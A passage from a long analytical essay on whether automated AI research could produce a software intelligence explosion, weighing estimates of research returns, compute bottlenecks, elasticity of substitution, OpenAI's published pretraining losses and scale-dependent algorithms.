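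Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Mathematics has since become a serious counterexample to their claim that such tasks will be few. In the autumn of 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, as Patel notes in a passage Smith quotes.

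Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so this doesn't refute the two specific predictions. One would fail if AI clearly beat teams of trained forecasters. The other, that adoption will be slow, would fail if a heavily regulated industry handed most of its work to AI within a few years.

### Many inputs growing together

In a 2025 interview on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production* with others, compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did become far more powerful, but farming, transport, finance and law changed at the same time, and the gains in each depended on the others. AI progress has likewise come from more chips, more data, better algorithms, more money and more people. Because these inputs grew together, we can't tell from the record how much progress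 any one of them would have produced alone.

Suppose progress depends on five equally important inputs, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, which means that one input is a poor substitute for another. If all five inputs grow tenfold, output grows tenfold. If one grows without limit while the other four stay fixed, output rises by only 25%. If σ were 1, the 900-fold increase in thinking that Forethought assumes would raise output 3.9 times here, and more thinking would raise it further. Much of the disagreement between Forethought and the two economists' case is about the value of σ. For AI research, the scarce input would most likely be computing power for experiments.

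Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have found that spending has driven much of AI's progress. According to Smith, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model and conclude from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If spending stopped growing, some of the recent acceleration would probably be lost.

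Erdil and Besiroglu still expect the economy to double every year or two once AI can replace workers across the board, because AI could then help to multiply the chips, factories and robots as well. They predict a delay until the other inputs catch up. In the interview, they also predicted that AI able to do any remote job would arrive around 2045 or later. That now looks late to some people in the field. The three researchers in the discussion Lambert heard all expected at least a passable AI remote worker within about three years.

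Fast progress while the other inputs stayed constant would be strong evidence against this view. METR's finding at Anthropic comes closest so far, because progress sped up although training compute grew no faster than before. But training compute still grew, and spending on data and staff presumably did too. A speedup at a company that had stopped adding chips would be much better evidence, but a company that did this would risk falling behind its competitors.

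## Does AI research get harder faster than AI can speed it up?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that good ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) supplied the standard evidence. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. In every case it examined, research effort was rising while output per researcher fell. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. The number of researchers needed to keep up that pace has risen 18-fold. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in output per researcher at about 6.8% a year.

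These figures are compatible with an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold decline at 6.8% a year takes about four decades. In that time, chip density doubled about twenty times and research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of density, an r of about 5. If transistors could have done the research themselves, chip progress would have exploded even though each advance was harder than the last. Ideas getting harder to find shows only that β is above zero, but β must be at least as large as λ to prevent an explosion.

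Genewein and colleagues expect AI researchers to be easy to multiply. They also point out that a company could run about twenty times as many within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But a company can take those chips only once, and none can afford to keep multiplying its supply by twenty. After that, extra researchers have to come from better software, and whether it arrives fast enough depends on r.

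### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose for now that no effort goes to waste (λ = 1) and that a field has produced 100 papers so far. If r is 1, software efficiency doubles each time the total number of papers doubles, so the next three doublings take 100, 200 and 400 new papers. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, who then write twice as many papers in the same time, so every doubling takes equally long.

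If r is 2, efficiency doubles each time the total number of papers rises by a factor of 1.41, so the next three doublings take 41, 59 and 83 new papers. The workforce doubles each time while the workload grows by a factor of only 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple each time, so the next three doublings take 300, 1,200 and 4,800 new papers. The workload quadruples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

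The growth equation has the same threshold when some effort does go to waste. Under full automation, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). When A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ). Since r is λ/β, β equals λ/r, and the factor becomes:

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

When r = 1, the exponent is zero for any λ, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. The table shows what happens at λ = 0.6 if the first doubling takes one month.

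| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for 10 doublings (a thousandfold gain) | Months for 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 25 | 176 |

Ten doublings take about a year and a half longer if r is 0.7 than if it is 1.3, and twenty take almost fourteen years longer. So r matters much more if software can still improve a lot than if it will soon reach its limits.

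For a given r, λ affects only how quickly the pace changes. Without crowding (λ = 1), the two factors would be 0.85 and 1.35 instead of 0.91 and 1.20, so crowding makes both an explosion and a fizzle more gradual. Lambert, however, expects λ to fall while ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate, which would lower r itself.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly. But if software has improved at a steady rate, the growing number of researchers must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of the research. In that case, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles per year divided by the number of times research effort doubles per year.

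Karthik Tadepalli lists the five published estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). One comes from *Estimating Idea Production* and two from Forethought. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI made the other two, using the number of published papers to measure research effort.

| Field | Source | Method | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
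| Chess programs | *Estimating Idea Production* | Statistical fit of the growth equation | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Efficiency gains against papers published | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Forethought's simulation | Efficiency gains, with a discount for fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Efficiency gains against papers published | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
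| Several fields | Forethought | Efficiency gains against growth in research effort | none | 1–4 |

Only chess has a central estimate below 1, and language models, the most relevant field, have the highest. That is some evidence for an explosion. But most of the ranges include 1, and some are statistical margins of error while others reflect judgement. Forethought's range of 1 to 4 also comes from years when hardware kept growing, and Forethought uses a lower range for fixed hardware.

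Research effort is hard to measure. A count of papers on language processing misses relevant work in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, and much of the inspiration for it came from image recognition. Counting every paper on image recognition, though, would add a great deal of work that never helped language models. Staff at the leading companies are easier to count, but those companies also use ideas from universities, where the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

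Progress is also hard to measure. According to Forethought, training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 to 6 months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota. For language models it doubled about every 8 months. The cost of running a language model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and possibly because of smaller profit margins. If research effort doubles every ten months, a software doubling time of 16 months gives an r of about 0.6, 8 months gives 1.25, and 3.6 months gives 2.8. The choice of measure alone can put r above or below the threshold.

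Measures of efficiency also omit much of what makes AI more useful, which makes r look too low. For example, developers turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training it to hold a helpful conversation and giving it a simple interface, and a measure based on the cost of training captures little of that. But some of the measured gains come from better data rather than better algorithms. In small-scale tests, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data contributed a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and better models a 3.7-fold gain.

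Even a perfect measurement of r from past data might not apply after AGI. The growth equation comes from studies of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. An estimate of r from the past few years is more trustworthy for a world with three times as many researchers than for one with a thousand times as many.

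### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The growth equation treats AI progress as a single quantity. As Tadepalli notes, this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency here, though most people would call it capability.

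With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff, an explosion requires AI both to get more efficient and to learn new tasks. If AI gets more efficient without learning new tasks, people become the bottleneck. In this model, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks can raise research output at most sixfold, however many copies its owner runs, and AI that can do 90% of them can raise it at most about 370-fold. If AI learns new tasks without getting more efficient, its owner has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. The supply of AI labour doesn't grow, and progress eventually slows.

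In symbols, a 1% rise in the level of AI technology, A, raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. An explosion occurs if and only if both of these conditions hold:

Efficiency: λη > β

Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Each condition has its own version of r. The efficiency returns are λη/β, and the capability returns are λμ/((1 − σ)β). In the long run, progress speeds up if and only if both exceed 1. Even if one condition fails, progress could speed up for a few years, because AI would still be taking over more of the work.

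Tadepalli estimates the two returns from six inputs. The table converts the growth rates into doublings a year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 1.33 doublings a year | 0.61–2.91 | Cost of running and training AI of fixed ability |
| Growth of research effort | 1.24 doublings a year | 0.92–1.66 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| Growth of the time horizon | 2.78 doublings a year | 2.27–3.40 | METR's tests since 2023 |
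| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Earlier estimates of software progress and growth in computing power |
| Tail index, k (how quickly long tasks thin out) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human working times on METR's test tasks |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Economic models of automation |

The efficiency returns are 1.33 divided by 1.24, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research thus makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the twofold minimum needed to sustain the next doubling. At this pace, research effort grows 18-fold in less than three and a half years. The same growth took the chip industry about four decades.

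The capability returns take more steps, because nobody has a full list of research tasks to check off. Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. If k is 1.31, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of this growth that he attributes to software, since an explosion on fixed hardware can't rely on more chips for training. Together the inputs give:

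(1.31 × 0.46 × 2.78) / ((1 − 0.61) × 1.24) ≈ 3.5

The published figure, calculated from unrounded inputs, is 3.45. It is less secure than it looks because it relies on few long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks used to estimate k took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Capability returns fall to about 1.4 if either k is as low as 0.52 or σ is zero, and to about 0.5 if both are true.

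All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew values for them from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability was too slow in 7%, and both were too slow in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support a precise estimate.

The median of the smaller return was 0.99. With that return, full automation and λ = 0.6, each doubling would take about 0.4% longer than the last. With a return of 1.07, each would take about 3% less time than the last. It would take years to tell these cases apart. The central estimates therefore suggest roughly steady exponential growth, which could still be very fast if AI researchers raise the pace sharply at the start.

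Efficiency was the smaller of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

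The real uncertainty is probably larger than the simulation implies. Tadepalli's value for efficiency progress combines four estimates:

- The computing power needed to run AI at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions halves 1.69 times a year. This estimate uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and gets half the total weight.
- The computing power needed to train a language model of fixed ability halves 1.43 times a year.
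- The equivalent figure for image recognition is 1.33.
- If one leaves out algorithms that mainly help large training runs, language models improved by only 0.13 doublings a year between 2012 and 2023.

Taken separately, these four estimates give efficiency returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The 0.10 estimate alone would rule out an explosion, and without it the combined figure would be about 1.24. Including it lowers the average but hardly affects the spread, because Tadepalli averages the four margins of error and doesn't add the disagreement between the estimates, so almost none of the 200,000 draws comes near 0.10.

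In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) explains how algorithms that help more at larger scales can inflate estimates of software progress. In his made-up example, an algorithm makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much computing power. An estimate that spans a decade of growing training runs counts this gain as software progress, although much of it needed more chips. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, when scale has changed much less, so their figures are only slightly too high. If he is right, the companies' figures are more reliable than the public estimates, which mostly span a decade or so.

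The growth rate of research effort is just as disputable. Tadepalli's appendix mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.3 doublings. Using that rate would raise the efficiency returns to about 4.4, but the rate is far below his range for research effort. Sector-wide staff numbers include many people who never work on the most advanced systems. But open-weight models also benefit from research across the sector, so the growth rate at the leading companies alone is probably too high to compare with those models' progress. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would lower the returns to about 0.8.

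The model doesn't include experiments, though Tadepalli considers computing power for them one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Many forecasts of an explosion rely on AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions, but the model treats this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. The model always leaves some research for people to do, so it can't describe full automation. The data also cover different periods, with staff figures starting in late 2022 and price data running from April 2024 to November 2025.

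### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Better data on efficiency may be on the way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (November 2026), published the company's losses from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki wanted to help companies agree on common limits for AI development, but the losses are also relevant to the returns to research.

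OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

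This acceleration is remarkable because each further reduction in loss usually takes many times more computing power than the last. But it doesn't mean that r has risen, because developers can reduce loss with more chips or better data as well as with better algorithms. To calculate algorithmic efficiency from the loss, researchers have to know how much computing power went into each model and how much the older methods would have needed to reach the same loss.

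Faster efficiency progress wouldn't answer the question either. If AI raised the growth of research effort from 1.2 to 3.6 doublings a year, and efficiency growth rose from 1.3 to 3.9 doublings a year as a result, progress would be three times as fast but r would still be about 1.1.

The timing may also be misleading. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. This let it apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. The figures fit this account fairly well. At the slow period's rate of 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already about 0.08 below GPT-3.5. So nearly all the improvement of the slow period came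 in its first few months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

If gw is right, estimates of r are too low for the years before 2026, when researchers were making advances that hadn't yet reached a finished model, and too high for the years after. Only an average over both periods would be informative.

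Mowshowitz reports two possible problems with the measurements. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, and it may not have corrected for this. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are. The sample of code is also small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

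Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards for good answers. The omission is large. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Vladimir Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that when loss is held fixed, open-weight models still gain capability over time, about half as fast as the best open-weight models do.

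This may partly explain why broader measures differ from the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no comparable break in their trends. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. An r calculated from pretraining loss could therefore differ a lot from one calculated from the finished models' capabilities.

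Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds some evidence for higher returns to research effort in the separate acceleration at Anthropic. He argues that part of that speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, and not from more research effort. Someone who doubts that AI did much of the research should therefore raise their estimate of what each unit of effort achieves. That follows only if the extra progress came from recent work, because a backlog like the one gw describes at OpenAI could speed up progress for a while without AI labour or higher returns.

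### Measurements that would narrow r

The most useful figure would be the computing power that the newest methods need to reach a fixed level of ability. Companies would have to measure it every few months, separately for training AI and for running it. Testing old and new algorithms at the same scale would show how much of the gain depends on larger training runs. Davidson has asked companies to publish such data.

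They would also have to report research effort over the same months, including the work AI does. Total headcount is a poor substitute because it includes salespeople and lawyers but leaves out AI agents. With both series, outsiders could calculate r for a single company without combining price data from one period with staff numbers from another.

Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, however, so it can't show how quickly an explosion or a fizzle would develop. A sudden change in research effort would reveal λ itself. If a company doubled its effort within a month and progress became 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.6. The arrival of coding agents may have caused such a jump in effort, but outsiders don't know how large it was.

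Some of this evidence probably exists already. Mowshowitz quotes an outsider who suspects that Anthropic redacted pretraining losses from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A month later Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. To estimate r from it, researchers would also need to know how much computing power and research effort went into each model.

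## Can more thinking make up for a fixed supply of computing power?

Most estimates of r come from years when companies were adding chips as well as researchers. If AI took over the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed, thinking would become abundant while computing power for experiments stayed limited. How much this limit would slow progress depends on σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments.

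### Why AI research needs experiments

Nobody can reliably work out from theory which changes will improve an AI system. A researcher with an idea for a better design usually trains one small model with the change and one without it, compares their errors, and repeats the test with larger models before anyone risks the change in an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs.

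More thinking can help AI researchers get more out of a fixed supply of computing power. They could discard bad ideas before testing them, design smaller experiments and stop failing ones early. Sceptics reply that these savings have a limit, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Once every experiment uses as little computing power as possible, they argue, each advance will need more experiments than the last and progress will slow.

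### The cap on progress

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines this objection with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the computing power for research, both equal to 1 today. The pace of software progress, Y, is then:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha) sets the importance of computing power, and Davidson uses 0.5, which weights both inputs equally. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

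When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. With computing power fixed at 1 and equal weights, the pace can therefore never exceed:

0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.83 the exponent is 5, so the cap is 32 times today's pace. At σ = 0.61 the exponent is about 1.56, so the cap is about 3 times today's pace. The table shows the pace of progress, relative to today's, for different amounts of thinking on the same chips.

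| σ | Twice the thinking | 900 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 30 | 1,000 | no cap |
| 0.91 | 1.41 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.61 | 1.36 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The 900-fold column uses the same increase in thinking as Forethought's simulation. A simplified version of that simulation needed a 6-fold speed-up to fit three years of AI progress into one, and a 20-fold speed-up to fit ten. With that increase and a σ of 0.83, three years of progress would fit into one but ten would not, because a 20-fold speed-up would take about 100,000 times as much thinking as today. A σ of 0.61 rules out both speed-ups.

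These caps depend heavily on the weights, which nobody has measured. If computing power had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the cap would be 1,024 at σ = 0.83 and about 9 at σ = 0.61. Crowding would lower the caps. If Y is the amount of useful research rather than the pace of progress, and λ is 0.6, 32 times as much research would make progress only 8 times as fast.

The cap of 3 at σ = 0.61 is half the sixfold limit in Tadepalli's model. In that model, people could move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but chips that already run experiments full time have no spare capacity to shift.

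Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the same formula into the growth equation in place of R. If σ is above 1, software progress explodes when r is above 1, as before. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, because doubling the thinking multiplies research effort by only 1.41. This r assumes that experiments grow along with thinking, whereas Forethought's 1.2 already includes a discount for fixed hardware. If σ is below 1, acceleration can't last unless ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Progress could still speed up for a while before nearing the cap.

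### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies do research as cheaply as they can. Under that assumption, when computing power gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company raises its computing power per researcher by σ%. A large σ suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

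This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computing power would impose no cap. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models. They measured the supply of such experiments by dividing research computing power by training computing power. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in their model, but zero is well within the margin of error, and if σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

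The two versions used the same company purchases, but one used the price of computing power and the other used the price of a near-frontier experiment. If the price of a calculation halves while training runs grow tenfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the size of a training run costs five times as much. In the real data, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that it was replacing people. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and companies that spend a growing share on something as its price rises probably have no good replacement for it.

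Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year data on research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite would make research computing power nine times that of final training runs, though the two figures may define training differently. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the ratio changed over time.

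The assumption weakens the second estimate more, because it holds one of the two inputs, the supply of near-frontier experiments, constant. In effect, the estimate of −0.10 reflects only whether companies with similar training budgets hired fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of chips. The headcounts also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

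Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training computing power should not have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu's paper is more useful for showing that the disagreement depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

### Objections to the cap

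Forethought reports that economists' estimates of σ for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, implying caps of roughly 2 to 100. Researchers at Epoch AI have used 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end early. Davidson thinks σ is higher for AI research, for several reasons.

One problem with the estimates is that they come from workplaces where the ratio of labour to machinery varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the table, doubling the amount of thinking makes progress 1.33 to 1.41 times as fast for every σ shown, so even good data from such workplaces would reveal little about the cap. This makes σ more uncertain but gives no reason to expect it to be high.

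Davidson also points out that long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, possibly because firms need time to find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research within days or weeks, but they would probably still need experiments to find out which new methods worked.

The estimates also don't include workers who become smarter or think faster. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. If that is right, σ can't be as low as 0.61 with equal weights, because better researchers alone would speed up progress by more than the cap allows. These are guesses about something nobody has tried, but they come from people who know the work.

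Davidson relies on similar judgements when he calls a cap below 10 implausible. He can think of many ways to use abundant thinking, from optimising every part of the software to inventing new approaches, and he thinks that together they would probably bring at least a tenfold gain. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

An experiment by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, gives the sceptic some support. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements. Since people could still make progress, the agents seem to have run out of good ideas, not computing power. The result is therefore evidence against expecting much from a large number of mid-2026 agents, but it provides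 little evidence about σ for AI that matches the best researchers.

Some routes to better AI, such as building better tools for existing models, may also need few large experiments. Davidson argues that companies will use whichever route makes the best use of abundant thinking, so a bottleneck can stall progress only if it blocks every route. That makes an early stall less likely, though a route that needs little computing power may not lead all the way to ASI.

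### Better software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson's best objection is that if software becomes twice as efficient, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever σ is. The cap therefore rises as software improves, and an explosion again requires only that r be above 1.

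This works fully only if the computing power needed for experiments falls as quickly as the computing power needed to run AI researchers. Many improvements reduce what it takes to run a finished model without reducing what it takes to train a new one. If experiments gained only three doublings of efficiency for every four that AI researchers gained, and σ was below 1, experiments would eventually limit the speed of progress and r would have to be above 1.33.

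A stronger reply is that useful experiments have to grow in scale with the largest models. If a useful test takes 1% of a company's chips, the company can run only 100 tests at once, however efficient its software becomes. More efficient software makes both the tests and the models they are meant to help develop more powerful.

Davidson suggests that ever smaller tests may be enough, and also argues that the reply conflicts with the past ten years of progress. Over that period, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible, yet algorithms have kept improving.

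But the experiments that companies call small have also grown. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that a leading company's small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more computing power than was available for such tests a few years ago. These mid-sized tests may be big enough to find the best ideas. Davidson's historical argument therefore shows that companies don't need a constant number of near-frontier tests, but not that progress would continue if the tests stopped growing, as they would on a fixed stock of chips.

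A company could avoid some of this by keeping its models at the same level of ability for a while and using every efficiency gain to reduce the computing power each test needs. That would delay smarter models but allow more researchers and more experiments.

After weighing all this in 2025, Forethought put σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite the shortage of computing power, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. He thought the shortage would probably matter little until the later stages. That seems a bit optimistic, since the table's pace after a 900-fold increase in thinking is 10 if σ is 0.83 and 30 if σ is 1.

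### Algorithms that need scale

Small tests are much less useful if the best ideas look unimpressive in them. Scale-dependent algorithms, which help more in larger training runs, may even look harmful in small ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed one modern component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same error. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combining all of them, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved it 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with published estimates for improvements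 they hadn't tested, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

They then compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one, which takes more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of training runs in 2023:

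| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The gains from the transformer and the better balance both depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. This suggests that most of the progress came from two discoveries whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady stream of discoveries. A series of ever larger transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, even if nobody invents anything new, but it doesn't improve at all when each model is measured against an ordinary transformer of the same size.

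The extrapolation is very long because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The 352-fold figure is also sensitive to how well LSTMs would have performed at sizes few people have tried. The experiments left out better data and reinforcement learning.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 estimate, had reached the opposite conclusion about scale. It tested whether algorithms change how quickly models improve with size and found a negligible effect. But it relied on statistical fits to published models. Such fits have trouble separating the effects of newer algorithms from those of larger training runs, because the two arrived together in those years. Even small controlled experiments are better evidence on this point.

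Josephson also found a large difference between improvements that work at any size and those that depend on scale. In tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Published estimates of the gains from the largest scale-dependent improvements were 10- to 50-fold or more. One scale-dependent improvement is multi-query attention, a method that saves memory. Researchers mainly tested it on small models in 2019, where memory was rarely a problem, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Josephson classified the improvements partly from the literature and didn't test each one at several sizes.

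### What scale-dependence does to an explosion

The relevant figure for a software explosion is how much algorithms would have improved without more computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates this from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. If runs had stayed at 10^18 calculations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so later progress would have been much slower.

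Even the slower rate is far above 0.13 doublings a year, Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency progress. That estimate corresponds to the 2.6-fold gain in the table, which leaves out scale-dependent algorithms. A company with a fixed stock of chips would still benefit from those algorithms at whatever scale it had reached, so 0.13 is probably too low.

Nearly halving progress would still matter, because it would lower Ho and Whitfill's r for language models from 1.89 to about 1.02. Davidson, writing for Forethought, assumed a similar halving when he conceded that scale-dependence could very plausibly block a software explosion. He attributes the halving to a shortage of computing power, not of data.

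Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the problem. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. Forethought cites two other studies that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold in large training runs. In both studies, the gain grows with scale.

Past progress may still be a poor guide to progress with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found algorithms for large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that use those chips better, as university researchers already do to some extent. Forethought adds that today's much larger computers may have opened up algorithms that nobody has looked for yet, so there could be more left to discover if an intelligence explosion started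 with a larger stock of chips. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how much progress such algorithms would allow.

### Months of training

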